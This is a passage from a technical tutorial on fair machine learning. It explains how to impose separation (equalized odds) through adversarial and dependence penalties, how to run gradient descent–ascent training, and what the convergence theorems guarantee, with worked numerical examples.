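| Sensitive attribute | Output | Measure to try first | Adversary | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | Class label | Squared maximal correlation or ERMI (equal here) | Closed-form table, one number per label | Equalises average scores, not thresholded decisions |
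| Several groups | Class label | ERMI | Matrix $W$, groups by labels | Same, and small groups count for little |
| Two groups, one very small | Score or label | Total variation distance | Network with absolute error averaged within groups | Slow adversary, abrupt response to $\beta$ |
| Two groups | Score or regression output | Polynomial maximal correlation, degree 1 for the attribute | Least squares | Differences beyond the chosen degree |
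| Several groups | Score or regression output | Mutual information | Small network with log loss | Adversary too weak or overfitted |
| Continuous | Score or regression output | Polynomial maximal correlation, degree 3 to 5 on both sides | Numerical optimiser | Rapidly oscillating dependence |
| Continuous, large sample | Score or regression output | Maximal correlation | Pair of networks | Overfitting, results that vary with the seed |
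| Any | Any numerical output | Distance covariance | None | Noise in small batches, cost of large ones |

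## Imposing separation by conditioning on the true outcome

Separation is independence among cases with the same true outcome, so each penalty for independence has a version that controls for the outcome. The adversary can receive the outcome as an input, or the developer can compute a penalty for each outcome class and add them up. In a third method, the adversary compares the real data with a copy whose sensitive attributes come from a sampler that uses the outcome but not the prediction.

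### Giving the adversary the outcome

In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang and colleagues give the adversary the true outcome $y$ along with the prediction $\hat{y}$ and leave the rest of the training unchanged. The adversary outputs a probability $q_\phi(a \mid \hat{y}, y)$ for each group $a$.

The adversary's accuracy becomes misleading because the outcome predicts the group. In the running example, the base rates are 0.6 and 0.4, so 60% of truly positive people belong to group 0 and 60% of truly negative people belong to group 1. Someone who knows only the outcome can therefore guess the group correctly 60% of the time. The perfect classifier's output is identical to the outcome and adds no information, so an adversary with both inputs also reaches 60%. A developer who compared this with the 50% expected from a coin toss would wrongly conclude that the classifier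 violates separation.

Only the gain over an adversary that has the outcome alone counts. In log loss, the largest possible gain is

$$H(A \mid Y) - H(A \mid \hat{Y}, Y) = I(\hat{Y}; A \mid Y)$$

This is the conditional mutual information, which is zero if and only if separation holds. Zhang and colleagues proved the corresponding guarantee that if an optimal adversary cannot get its loss below $H(A \mid Y)$, the predictor satisfies separation. Training code can omit $H(A \mid Y)$, as it can $H(A)$, but its value is needed to interpret the training log. In the example it is 0.673, so an adversary whose loss is stuck at 0.693 has not even learned how the outcome relates to the group.

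Measuring the gain in accuracy is not enough either. The adjusted classifier from the earlier table violates separation, but all the truly positive people it rejects are from group 0, and all the truly negative people it accepts are from group 1. An adversary given only the true outcome would already assign them to those groups, so its accuracy stays at 60% when it also receives the classifier's prediction. Its log loss falls from 0.673 to 0.618, because it can assign the correct group with certainty for the tenth of the population that the classifier gets wrong.

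The adversary must also be able to model an interaction between $\hat{y}$ and $y$. Suppose group 1 has the higher true-positive rate and group 0 has the higher false-positive rate. A positive prediction is then evidence for group 1 when $y=1$ and for group 0 when $y=0$. A logistic regression with one coefficient for $\hat{y}$ and one for $y$ cannot represent this reversal, and the two effects can cancel. Adding the product $\hat{y}y$ as an input, or using a hidden layer, fixes this. Another risk is that the adversary learns to predict the group from $y$ alone. Zhang and colleagues designed their adversary for census data to prevent this, because they thought it might be a local minimum that is difficult to escape.

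### One penalty per outcome class

Baharlouei and colleagues instead compute the squared maximal correlation within each outcome class and add up the results:

$$\min_\theta \; L(\theta) + \beta \sum_{y} \rho^2(\hat{Y}, A \mid Y = y)$$

Madras and colleagues do the same with absolute error, which they average separately within each cell, meaning each combination of group and outcome. With two groups, their objective simplifies to

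$$D(\theta,\phi) = \sum_y \Big( E[h_\phi(\hat{Y}, y) \mid A=1, Y=y] - E[h_\phi(\hat{Y}, y) \mid A=0, Y=y] \Big)$$

An adversary that ignores the prediction gives everyone in a class the same output, so each difference is zero and there is no baseline to subtract. For yes/no predictions, the maximum is the gap in true-positive rates plus the gap in false-positive rates.

| Best adversary's result | Perfect classifier | Adjusted classifier |
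|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from the outcome alone | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy from outcome and prediction | 60% | 60% |
| Gain in log loss | 0 | 0.055 nats |
| Absolute-error objective, summed over classes | 0 | 0.33 |
| Squared maximal correlation, summed over classes | 0 | 0.15 |

Both sums give every class equal weight, however rare it is. Conditional mutual information weights each class by its share of the population, so if 1% of borrowers default, unequal treatment of defaulters adds little to a log-loss penalty.

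When the outcome and attribute are discrete, the developer doesn't need an adversary. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) estimates the conditional mutual information, $I$, directly from sample frequencies and uses it as the penalty. Xu also proved a bound that helps interpret $I$. For any function of the prediction and any function of the attribute, both with values between −1 and 1 and mean zero in every outcome class, the average absolute covariance within classes is at most $\sqrt{2I}$. Even a value of 0.005 nats therefore allows an average covariance of 0.1.

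Equal opportunity is the special case that keeps only one class, usually the truly positive cases. It then requires equal true-positive rates but not equal false-positive rates. Baharlouei and colleagues' sum reduces to a single term, as does the sum in Madras and colleagues, who treat $Y=0$ as the favourable outcome. Zhang and colleagues train the adversary only on cases from the chosen class, so the outcome is constant and the adversary doesn't need it as an input. The adversary's baseline is the group shares within that class. In the running example, a classifier that accepts every truly positive person and also one in six of group 1's negative cases satisfies equal opportunity but violates separation.

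### How few cases a cell can hold

Conditioning on the outcome divides the data into smaller cells. Suppose that 10% of people belong to a minority group and that 20% of each group are truly positive. A minibatch of 128 then contains an average of $128 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 \approx 2.6$ minority positives and 23 majority positives. About 8% of batches contain no minority positives, and 27% contain at most one.

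A penalty that averages within cells therefore takes much of its gradient from two or three people. Each minority positive has about nine times the influence of a majority positive, and the direction of the step depends heavily on which few people are in the batch. Even if both groups have a true-positive rate of 0.8, the rates measured on 3 and 23 people will differ by about 0.2 on average by chance. When a batch has no minority positives, the program must skip the comparison to avoid dividing by zero. A log-loss adversary that pools all the cases avoids the division, but minority positives then supply only 2% of its loss, so their signal is weak rather than noisy.

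One remedy is to divide each cell's total by its expected size, here 2.56, instead of its actual size in the batch. For a fixed adversary, this makes the gradient of the absolute-error penalty correct on average, though still noisy. Reducing the noise requires more minority positives per step, and a batch of 1,500 would hold about 30. Alternatively, the program can draw 32 people from each of the four cells and reweight the prediction loss to match the population.

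Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoid division by zero by adding 2 to each group's count when they average predictions. This does little harm in a large dataset but would be a poor choice for small cells. With 23 majority and 3 minority positives, a classifier that accepts all of them would appear to have true-positive rates of 23/25 and 3/5, a gap of 0.32, although both rates are actually 1.

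Larger batches do not help if the training set itself has few minority positives. Using COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, Laakom and colleagues found that the independence gap was larger on new data than on training data, both under ordinary training and under all three fairness penalties they tried. The increase was most noticeable when the training set was small, and in some cases a penalty doubled it. Separation divides the same data into at least twice as many cells, so the problem is likely to be worse there.

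### Comparing real attributes with resampled ones

Romano, Bates and Candès (2020), in *Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes*, give the adversary a different task. For each training case, a sampler draws an artificial attribute $\tilde{A}$ from the distribution of $A$ given $Y$, without using the prediction, so the triple $(\hat{Y}, \tilde{A}, Y)$ satisfies separation. The adversary receives either this triple or the real one, $(\hat{Y}, A, Y)$, and estimates which one it received. Romano and colleagues proved that the two triples have the same distribution if and only if the predictor satisfies separation.

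This fixes the baseline at 50%, because the real and artificial attributes are related to the outcome in the same way. In the running example, the sampler assigns truly positive people to group 0 with probability 0.6 and truly negative people with probability 0.4. The best adversary is 50% accurate for the perfect classifier and 54% accurate for the adjusted one, so its accuracy now reveals the violation.

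In each round of training, the program draws new artificial attributes, takes several gradient steps for the adversary and then the same number for the predictor. Romano and colleagues found adversarial training sensitive to its settings, so they added a second penalty to stabilise it, the squared difference between the covariances of $\hat{Y}$ with $A$ and with $\tilde{A}$.

*Task-tailored Pre-processing*, by Sohn and colleagues, applies the same resampling to a chi-square penalty.

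### When the outcome is continuous

In regression, almost every case has its own outcome value, so most classes contain only one person and allow no comparison between groups. Dividing outcomes into bands creates usable classes but changes the criterion. Among people who earn between 40,000 and 60,000, true incomes can still differ by group, and a perfect predictor would be penalized for reproducing those differences.

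As Zhang and colleagues point out, an adversary that takes the outcome as an input can handle a continuous outcome without modification. The baseline $H(A \mid Y)$ is harder to obtain in this case. It can't be computed from a table of counts, so the developer has to train a second adversary on the outcome alone. If this second adversary is too weak, the baseline loss is too high, and the gain suggests dependence that does not exist.

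Resampling also works, provided that the sampler can estimate the distribution of $A$ given a continuous $Y$. For a binary attribute, Romano and colleagues estimate the density of outcomes in each group and apply Bayes' rule:

$$P(A=1 \mid Y=y) = \frac{p(y \mid A=1)\,P(A=1)}{p(y \mid A=1)\,P(A=1) + p(y \mid A=0)\,P(A=0)}$$

They tested the method on simulated data in which 90% of people belonged to the majority group and a different feature predicted the outcome in each group. Ordinary linear regression had a root mean squared error of 1.79 for the majority and 4.96 for the minority. Adding the penalty made the errors similar by lowering the minority's to 3.07 and raising the majority's to 3.35. Because the majority is nine times as large, the overall error rose from 2.29 to 3.33.

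Sampling attributes given the outcome is harder when there are several attributes of different types, such as race, sex and age. Lai and Guan (2024), in *Flexible Fairness Learning via Inverse Conditional Permutation*, instead shuffle the attribute records among people. They choose each shuffle with probability proportional to the likelihood of the outcomes given the reassigned attributes. This requires only a model of the outcome given the attributes, which can be fitted by ordinary regression or classification.

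*Fair Supervised Learning with A Simple Random Sampler of Sensitive Attributes* uses a simpler method, drawing artificial attributes from the whole dataset without regard to the outcome. It then corrects the mismatch by giving each artificial triple the weight

$$\frac{p(a, y)}{p(a)\,p(y)}$$

In the running example, the two common combinations of group and outcome have weight 1.2, and the other two have weight 0.8. For continuous or mixed variables, the weights come from a classifier trained to distinguish real pairs $(A, Y)$ from randomly matched ones.

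In the experiments, the method was fairly robust to badly estimated weights, and there is a mathematical reason to expect this. Wrong weights change how much each combination of attribute and outcome counts among the artificial triples. A flexible adversary can exploit this mismatch using only the attribute and outcome, whatever the predictor does. The error therefore changes the penalty's value under separation, but the penalty is still lowest there as long as every real combination has some weight. The same holds for errors in Romano and colleagues' sampler, except that a wrong sampler would bias their covariance term.

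Huang and Liu use a kernel instead of classes. Their conditional distance covariance makes a separate comparison around each person, giving other people more weight the closer their outcomes are to that person's. In principle this suits a continuous outcome, but they tested it only on classification and left regression to future work. Their formula also weights each comparison by the fourth power of the estimated density of outcomes at that person's outcome. If positive outcomes are a quarter as common as negative ones and the kernel is narrow, a comparison around a positive case gets about 1/256 of the weight of one around a negative case. The penalty would then do little to reduce differences in true-positive rates.

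Recent work on regression also casts doubt on the measures used to judge whether a penalty has worked. A common approach approximates conditional mutual information with auxiliary classifiers that predict the attribute, and *FairReweighing* (2025) extended it to continuous attributes. *Comparative Separation* (2026) warns that these classifiers may introduce their own errors and biases. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement* (2025) compared separation scores from five such classifiers, including logistic regression and a version of it with a polynomial kernel. In one setting, the rankings from these two had a correlation close to zero, so which model looked fairer depended on the classifier used to compute the score.

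## Running gradient descent–ascent step by step

Once the developer has chosen a dependence measure, the training program has to lower the prediction loss and the dependence together, while the adversary that measures the dependence is still learning. A typical program has three stages:

```
inputs: data (x, a, y), penalty weight β, adversary steps K,
        learning rates η_θ (predictor) and η_φ (adversary)

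# 1. Pretrain the predictor
repeat until the validation loss levels off:
    draw a batch
    θ ← θ − η_θ ∇_θ L(θ)

# 2. Fit the adversary to the pretrained predictor
repeat until D levels off on held-out data:
    draw a batch and compute predictions, θ frozen
    φ ← φ + η_φ ∇_φ D(θ, φ)

# 3. Alternate
for t = 1, ..., T:
    repeat K times:
        draw a batch and compute predictions, θ frozen
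        φ ← φ + η_φ ∇_φ D(θ, φ)
    draw a fresh batch, φ frozen
    θ ← θ − η_θ ∇_θ [ L(θ) + β D(θ, φ) ]
```

The program treats the predictions as fixed data during the adversary's updates, but during the predictor's update the gradient must pass back through the adversary to the predictions. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* points out that the adversary must therefore receive the predictor's continuous output, because a thresholded label has no useful gradient.

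The predictor doesn't have to be a neural network. In *Fair Adversarial Gradient Tree Boosting*, Grari, Ruf and colleagues (2019) built it from decision trees, fitting each new tree to the negative gradient of the objective with respect to the current predictions. They included the adversary's term in that gradient, so only the adversary had to be differentiable.

They also included the second stage because the predictor sometimes outpaced the adversary from the start when they did not first fit the adversary to a biased predictor.

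### One round by hand

Take the perfect classifier, with selection rates of 0.6 and 0.4, and the adversary for a binary attribute that Baharlouei and colleagues solve in closed form. The adversary has two weights, $w_1$ for accepted people and $w_0$ for rejected people. With groups of equal size, its objective is

$$D(\theta, w) = 4\sum_i \Big[ w_i\big(P(\hat{Y}=i, A=1) - P(\hat{Y}=i, A=0)\big) - w_i^2\,P(\hat{Y}=i) \Big]$$

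and its maximum is the squared maximal correlation.

The predictor has four adjustable parameters, each the probability of accepting a person from one combination of group and outcome. A real model could not have these parameters, because the outcome is not one of its inputs. Let $L$ be the average probability of an error, and let $\beta = 2.5$, the weight for which the best gap is 0.1.

The adversary moves first. Its best weights, found earlier, are $w_1 = -0.1$ and $w_0 = 0.1$, which give $D = 0.04$.

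The predictor moves next, with the weights held at these values. Because the squared weights are equal and cancel, raising one person's acceptance probability changes their contribution to $D$ at a rate of $4(w_0 - w_1) = 0.8$ in group 0 and $-0.8$ in group 1. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives 2 and $-2$. The same increase changes the person's error probability at a rate of $-1$ if they are truly positive and $1$ if they are truly negative.

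| Group and outcome | Share of population | Slope of error | Slope of penalty | Total × share | New acceptance probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, positive | 0.3 | −1 | +2 | +0.3 | 0.97 |
| Group 0, negative | 0.2 | +1 | +2 | +0.6 | 0 |
| Group 1, positive | 0.2 | −1 | −2 | −0.6 | 1 |
| Group 1, negative | 0.3 | +1 | −2 | −0.3 | 0.03 |

The last column uses a learning rate of 0.1. The values in the two middle rows would fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so the program resets them to 0 or 1.

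The selection rates are now 0.582 and 0.418, so the gap has fallen from 0.2 to 0.164. The error has risen from 0 to 1.8%, and the objective $L + \beta D$ has fallen from 0.100 to 0.085. In the next round, the adversary's best weights are $-0.082$ and $0.082$, the predictor's step is smaller, and the gap falls to 0.141. Each round removes 36% of the gap's remaining distance to 0.1.

### Why the predictor can treat the adversary as fixed

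The best adversary depends on the predictor, so it may seem wrong to hold the weights constant while differentiating. Let $M(\theta) = \max_\phi D(\theta, \phi)$, and let $\phi^*(\theta)$ be the adversary that attains the maximum. If $\phi^*$ changes smoothly with $\theta$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla M(\theta) = \nabla_\theta D(\theta, \phi^*) + \left(\frac{\partial \phi^*}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\phi D(\theta, \phi^*)$$

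At an unconstrained maximum, the slope in $\phi$ is zero, so the second term vanishes. In the example, differentiating the squared gap directly, without an adversary, also gives a rate of 0.8, which confirms this.

Danskin's theorem gives the result without assuming that $\phi^*$ changes smoothly. Its standard form requires that $D$ and its gradient in $\theta$ be continuous, that $\phi$ range over a closed and bounded set, and that the maximiser be unique. Then $M$ is differentiable, with gradient $\nabla_\theta D(\theta, \phi^*)$. Baharlouei and colleagues use a version in which strong concavity (curving downwards at least at some minimum rate in every direction) guarantees the unique maximiser. Their alternating algorithm is therefore ordinary gradient descent on the penalised loss.

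The uniqueness condition can fail, for example when an absolute-error adversary faces a yes/no classifier that selects both groups at equal rates. Guessing group 0 for accepted people is then as good as guessing group 1, but the two guesses give the predictor opposite gradients. The penalty is the absolute gap between the groups' selection rates, which has a kink at zero. Ties between adversaries that compute the same function are harmless because they give the same gradient. For example, reordering a network's hidden units changes its parameters but not its output.

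A neural adversary raises a harder problem. Gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum, and the theorem says nothing about the gradient there.

### The error from a partly fitted adversary

If the adversary in the example is only halfway to its best weights, at $-0.05$ and $0.05$, it measures a dependence of 0.03, three quarters of the true 0.04. But the penalty's slope is 0.4, only half its value of 0.8 at the best weights. Multiplied by $\beta = 2.5$, this slope exactly cancels the slope of the error for group 0's positive cases and group 1's negative cases, so the predictor does not move.

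More generally, near the maximum, the error in the measured dependence shrinks with the square of the adversary's distance from $\phi^*$, while the error in the predictor's gradient shrinks only in proportion to that distance. The gradient can therefore still be inaccurate when the dependence estimate looks nearly converged.

If $D$ is strongly concave in $\phi$ with curvature at least $\mu$, and $\nabla_\theta D$ changes by at most $\ell$ per unit of $\phi$, then

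$$\|\nabla_\theta D(\theta, \phi) - \nabla M(\theta)\| \le \ell\,\|\phi - \phi^*\| \le \frac{\ell}{\mu}\,\|\nabla_\phi D(\theta, \phi)\|$$

A developer can easily compute the last norm on a large batch and log it to check whether the adversary stays near its optimum as the model changes. For the binary adversary, $\mu$ is proportional to the frequency of the rarest predicted label. If the model accepts only 1% of people, the adversary's weight for accepted people can therefore have a large error even when its gradient is small.

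### How many adversary steps to take

An adversary that stops learning is worse than one that learns slowly. If the adversary's weights stayed fixed after the first round of the example, the predictor would receive the same gradient at every step, so the gap would fall by 0.036 each time and pass zero at the sixth step. Eventually the predictor would reject everyone in group 0 and accept everyone in group 1.

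Baharlouei and colleagues found the same behaviour in fair clustering. They placed two people from one group at $-5$ and $-4$ on a line and two from the other group at 4 and 5, so that each cluster began with a single group. With a large penalty weight, an algorithm that reassigned all four people before updating the adversary kept moving everyone to the opposite cluster and back. They avoided this by updating the adversary after each person was reassigned.

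Published programs differ in the number of adversary steps, $K$. Grari, El Hajouji and colleagues take one adversary step per predictor step in *Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization*. Grari, Charpentier and Detyniecki take several in *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning* (2022), and say that the more accurate estimate of dependence makes learning much more stable. The tree-boosting method also takes several per tree, so that the predictor does not dominate the adversary.

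*Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague, 2026), which uses networks made of adjustable curves, is at the other extreme. Its published algorithm fits the adversary once for each resolution of the curves, then trains the classifier for many epochs (passes through the data) without updating the adversary, which risks the overshoot in the example.

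When the inner problem has a closed-form solution, the program should use it, because one exact step then replaces the inner loop. Baharlouei and colleagues trained a small network on census data in 731 seconds without their penalty and 915 seconds with it, an increase of 25%. For a neural adversary, $K = 5$ adversary steps per predictor step is a reasonable starting point. If doubling $K$ noticeably changes the measured dependence or the predictor's path, the adversary was lagging behind the predictor.

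### The two learning rates

The adversary's learning rate, $\eta_\phi$, controls how far each of the $K$ steps moves its weights. In the example, one gradient step multiplies the distance between a weight and its best value by $1 - 4\eta_\phi$. With a rate of 0.1, an adversary that starts from zero covers 40% of the distance in one step and 92% in five. Covering 40% is not enough to move the predictor when $\beta = 2.5$, which is another reason to fit the adversary before min–max training begins. With a rate above 0.5, each step overshoots and leaves the weights farther from their best values, so they diverge.

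The predictor's learning rate should be low enough that the best adversary changes only a little between rounds. *Improved Adversarial Learning for Fair Classification* (Celis and Keswani, 2019) sets the predictor's rate to at most half the adversary's and lowers it over time in its convergence analysis, but uses 0.1 for both in its experiments. $K$ and the learning rates partly substitute for each other, because a developer can help a lagging adversary by raising $K$, raising $\eta_\phi$ or lowering $\eta_\theta$. Lowering $\eta_\theta$ is the safest of these for stability but slows training.

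If a program differentiates $L + \beta D$ for both players, the adversary's gradient is multiplied by $\beta$. Under plain gradient ascent, changing the penalty weight $\beta$ then also changes how fast the adversary learns, and at $\beta = 0$ it learns nothing. The program above avoids this by updating the adversary with the gradient of $D$ alone.

### Simultaneous updates and gradient reversal

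An alternating program updates the adversary first, then computes the predictor's gradient using the adversary's new parameters. A simultaneous program computes both gradients from the old parameters before updating either model.

The simplest objective for which simultaneous and alternating steps behave differently is $\theta\phi$, which has a saddle point at the origin. Simultaneous steps of size $\eta$ multiply the distance from the origin by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$, so with $\eta = 0.1$ the parameters are 64% further away after 100 steps. Alternating steps circle the origin at a roughly constant distance, so neither method reaches the saddle point. If the objective curves downwards in the adversary's parameter $\phi$, as $\theta\phi - \phi^2/2$ does, the circling shrinks and both methods converge when the steps are small. Alternation is the safer default, and it requires only an extra pass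 through the data.

Gradient reversal updates the predictor and the adversary simultaneously, using a single backward pass. The technique comes from domain-adversarial training, and Raff and Sylvester applied it to fair classification in 2018. The developer inserts a layer between the predictor and the adversary. This layer leaves the prediction unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by $-\beta$ in the backward pass.

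The program then minimises $L + \ell_A$, where $\ell_A$ is the adversary's log loss. The adversary's parameters come after the layer and receive the gradient $\nabla_\phi \ell_A$, which trains the adversary to predict the group. The predictor's parameters come before the layer and receive $\nabla_\theta L - \beta \nabla_\theta \ell_A$, which trains the predictor to make the group harder to predict. An ordinary optimiser can update both sets of parameters, even with different learning rates.

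The minus sign has to be in the gradient reversal layer. If the developer instead minimises $L - \beta \ell_A$ over all parameters, the adversary learns to increase its own loss, and the objective can fall without limit. Gradient reversal also allows only one adversary step per predictor step, on the same batch. A developer who needs a larger $K$ can add separate adversary updates, but the technique then loses much of its simplicity.

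### Batch size and standardised outputs

Baharlouei and colleagues used batches of 128 for their network, which in the running example would contain about 64 accepted people each. An adversary weight computed from those 64 people has a standard error of about 0.06, which is large compared with its true value of $-0.1$. Averaging the counts over the last 20 batches reduces the error to about 0.014, as long as the predictor changes little over those batches.

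The program should also draw a fresh batch for the predictor's update, so that the predictor does not train against chance patterns the adversary has just fitted. Sharing a batch does much less harm when the adversary takes only one small step on it, as Grari, Ruf and colleagues do when they penalise the chi-square divergence.

The batch also supplies the mean $m_f$ and variance $\sigma_f^2$ that standardise the outputs in the two-network estimate of maximal correlation:

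$$\hat{f}_i = \frac{f_i - m_f}{\sqrt{\sigma_f^2 + \epsilon}}$$

Suppose a batch of four people has outputs 1, 3, 5, 7 from the network $f$ and 0, 0, 1, 1 from the network $g$. After standardisation, ignoring $\epsilon$, the outputs of $f$ become $-1.34, -0.45, 0.45, 1.34$ and those of $g$ become $-1, -1, 1, 1$. The correlation is the average product of the paired values, 0.89.

Doubling every output of $f$ leaves the correlation at 0.89. But if the program treated $m_f$ and $\sigma_f$ as constants when differentiating, it would compute the gradient as if doubling the outputs doubled the objective. The updates would then go towards increasing the scale of the outputs, which the next standardisation would undo. Differentiating through the mean and variance prevents this.

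The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero when a network gives everyone the same output. It should be far smaller than the variance of the outputs. If it equals the variance, $\hat{f}$ and the measured correlation are both multiplied by about 0.71. The batch must also be large enough, because in a batch of two people, any pair of non-constant transformations has a correlation of 1 or $-1$, whatever the predictor does.

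### A fixed or rising penalty weight

A fixed $\beta$ keeps the objective fixed, so different runs are easy to compare, but it disrupts a pretrained predictor when the penalty first applies. In their tree-boosting experiments, Grari and colleagues saw accuracy drop sharply when the bias fell suddenly. Raising $\beta$ gradually from zero to its final value makes the change less abrupt.

Zhang and colleagues raised the weight for a different reason. Their first attempts to impose separation ran into local minima, and the resulting models were often closer to independence. Increasing the weight during training helped the predictor satisfy separation more strictly. They also shrank the predictor's step size to prevent divergence, since the adversarial term's effect on each update depends on the product of the weight and the learning rate. For example, if the weight grows as $\sqrt{t}$ and the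 learning rate shrinks as $1/t$, the product still falls as $1/\sqrt{t}$.

If the weight keeps rising throughout training, the trade-off between accuracy and fairness depends on when training stops. In the running example, the optimal gap is $1/(4\beta)$, so with $\beta = \sqrt{t}$ it is 0.025 after 100 steps and 0.0025 after 10,000. It is usually better to raise the weight to a chosen value and then hold it there, unless the program adjusts it automatically to meet a stated constraint.

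### Removing part of the task gradient

Zhang and colleagues also changed the direction of the predictor's step. Write $\mathbf{g} = \nabla_\theta L$ for the task gradient and $\mathbf{a} = \nabla_\theta \ell_A$ for the gradient of the adversary's log loss. The normal update moves the predictor along $-(\mathbf{g} - \alpha \mathbf{a})$, where $\alpha$ is the penalty weight. If $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{a}$ point in similar directions and $\alpha$ is small, this step lowers both losses, so it helps the adversary. The projected update first removes the part of $\mathbf{g}$ that lies along $\mathbf{a}$:

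$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\left(\mathbf{g} - \frac{\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{a}}{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{a}}\,\mathbf{a} - \alpha\,\mathbf{a}\right)$$

Consider a predictor with two parameters, $\mathbf{g} = (4, 0)$, $\mathbf{a} = (1, 1)$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and a learning rate of 0.1. The part of $\mathbf{g}$ along $\mathbf{a}$ is $\tfrac{4}{2}(1,1) = (2,2)$, and removing it leaves $(2,-2)$. Subtracting $\alpha\mathbf{a}$ then gives $(1.5, -2.5)$. The changes in the two losses, to first order, are:

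| Update | Direction before the minus sign | Change in prediction loss | Change in adversary's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task gradient only | (4, 0) | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Normal | (3.5, −0.5) | −1.4 | −0.3 |
| Projection with $\alpha = 0$ | (2, −2) | −0.8 | 0 |
| Projected | (1.5, −2.5) | −0.6 | +0.1 |

Only the last update makes the adversary's task harder. The third row leaves the adversary's loss unchanged here, but Zhang and colleagues point out that noisy gradients would probably help the adversary if the $\alpha$ term were missing.

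The normal update with a weight of 2.5 would give exactly the same step, $(1.5, -2.5)$. In general, the projected update is a normal update whose weight is recalculated at every step as

$$\alpha + \frac{\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{a}}{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{a}}$$

This weight can grow without limit as $\mathbf{a}$ shrinks. If we apply the projection to the squared maximal correlation in the running example, the task gradient and the penalty gradient point in opposite directions, and the effective weight is $\alpha$ plus $1/(4 \times \text{gap})$. That is $\alpha + 1.25$ at a gap of 0.2 and $\alpha + 25$ at a gap of 0.01. Any positive $\alpha$ then drives the gap towards zero, so $\alpha$ controls the speed of training rather than the trade-off between accuracy and dependence.

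Celis and Keswani's modified update has the same formula, but $\alpha$ falls over time, for example as $1/\sqrt{t}$. They control the trade-off by choosing among the models produced during training. The user sets a minimum ratio between the groups' selection rates, and the program keeps the most accurate model that meets it on the training data. When they varied how quickly $\alpha$ fell, the final accuracy and selection-rate ratio hardly changed, which is expected if $\alpha$ mainly affects speed. A version with accelerated gradient descent reached high accuracy and fairness in fewer steps.

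Unusually, as they write the updates, both players do gradient ascent on the same function, which is the negative of the adversary's log loss minus a squared difference between the groups' scores. With the first term alone, the predictor would be rewarded for revealing the group, so any gain in fairness has to come from the second term.

Celis and Keswani found that the modified update achieved much better fairness than the normal one, but their theoretical argument for it assumes a small weight. In the two-parameter example, the normal update helps the adversary only while $\alpha$ is below 2, and a larger weight fixes the problem without a projection. Grari and colleagues compared two existing adversarial methods, one with the projection and one without, after tuning both to a selection-rate ratio of about 90%. The results were similar, and they concluded that the projection did not help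 with independence.

The projection removes the part of the task gradient along $\mathbf{a}$ even when that part would have raised the adversary's loss. If $\mathbf{g}$ were $(-4, 0)$ in the example, an ordinary task step would raise the adversary's loss by 0.4, while the projected step would raise it by only 0.1. Applying the projection only when $\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{a}$ is positive avoids this.

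## What the convergence theorems guarantee

In the running example, every round of training brought the gap closer to 0.1, the best value for $\beta = 2.5$. The adversary had a closed form there and the penalised loss had a single minimum. A neural network's loss can have many local minima, and finding the lowest is NP-hard in general. Convergence theorems therefore have a more modest aim. They bound the computation that training needs to reach a stationary point of the penalised loss

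$$J(\theta) = \max_\phi \left[ L(\theta) + \beta D(\theta, \phi) \right]$$

If $J$ is differentiable, a point is stationary to accuracy $\epsilon$ when $\|\nabla J(\theta)\| \le \epsilon$. The theorems give the computation needed to reach such a point as a power of $1/\epsilon$. Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the computation by 4 at a rate of $\epsilon^{-2}$, by 16 at $\epsilon^{-4}$, by 32 at $\epsilon^{-5}$, and by 256 at $\epsilon^{-8}$.

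This definition is useless when $J$ has kinks. The absolute gap $|g|$ has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so a gap of 0.0001 is no closer to stationary than a gap of 0.2. The theorems for this case use a smoothed version of $J$ called the Moreau envelope:

$$J_s(\theta) = \min_{\theta'} \left[ J(\theta') + \ell\,\|\theta' - \theta\|^2 \right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the fastest rate at which the gradient of $L + \beta D$ can change. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2019) explain in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* that if the gradient of $J_s$ at a point has norm at most $\epsilon$, then $J$ itself is nearly flat somewhere within a distance of $\epsilon/2\ell$ from that point.

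### Four cases

The difficulty depends on the shape of the objective in each player's parameters. If the objective is strongly concave in $\phi$, with curvature at least $\mu$, the condition number $\kappa = \ell/\mu$ measures how unevenly it curves. A large $\kappa$ means the objective is nearly flat in some direction, so the adversary learns slowly there.

| Shape in $\theta$ and in $\phi$ | Fairness adversaries | Gradients that descent–ascent needs |
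|---|---|---|
| Convex, concave | One coefficient on a covariance, with a linear regression as predictor | $\epsilon^{-2}$ |
| Nonconvex, strongly concave | Table for a binary attribute; ERMI's matrix $W$, if no predicted label becomes too rare | $\kappa^2\epsilon^{-2}$ on full data; $\kappa^3\epsilon^{-4}$ on large batches; $\kappa^3\epsilon^{-5}$ on single cases |
| Nonconvex, concave | $W$ without that condition; absolute error with one output per label; logistic regression with bounded coefficients | $\epsilon^{-6}$ on full data; $\epsilon^{-8}$ on batches |
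| Nonconvex, nonconcave | Neural networks, including the pair that estimates maximal correlation | No general bound |

The first row has little use in fairness work. A covariance penalty on a linear regression is convex in the coefficients, but it removes only linear dependence. Penalties that also detect nonlinear dependence are usually nonconvex in $\theta$, and so is the prediction loss of a neural network.

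Neural adversaries are in the last row because gradient ascent on their parameters can stop at a local maximum. Lin and colleagues reviewed the work on this case and found results that were local, asymptotic or dependent on special conditions, including one showing that descent–ascent can settle at points that are not equilibria. A developer can move a neural adversary up one row by freezing its hidden layers and training only a final logistic layer, but the adversary then detects only what the frozen features can express.

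The singular-vector adversary for several groups does not fit any row. Its objective is convex in the vector $v$, so gradient ascent is not guaranteed to find the global maximum. A singular value decomposition does find it, which is all the relevant theorem requires.

### Why the adversary must move faster

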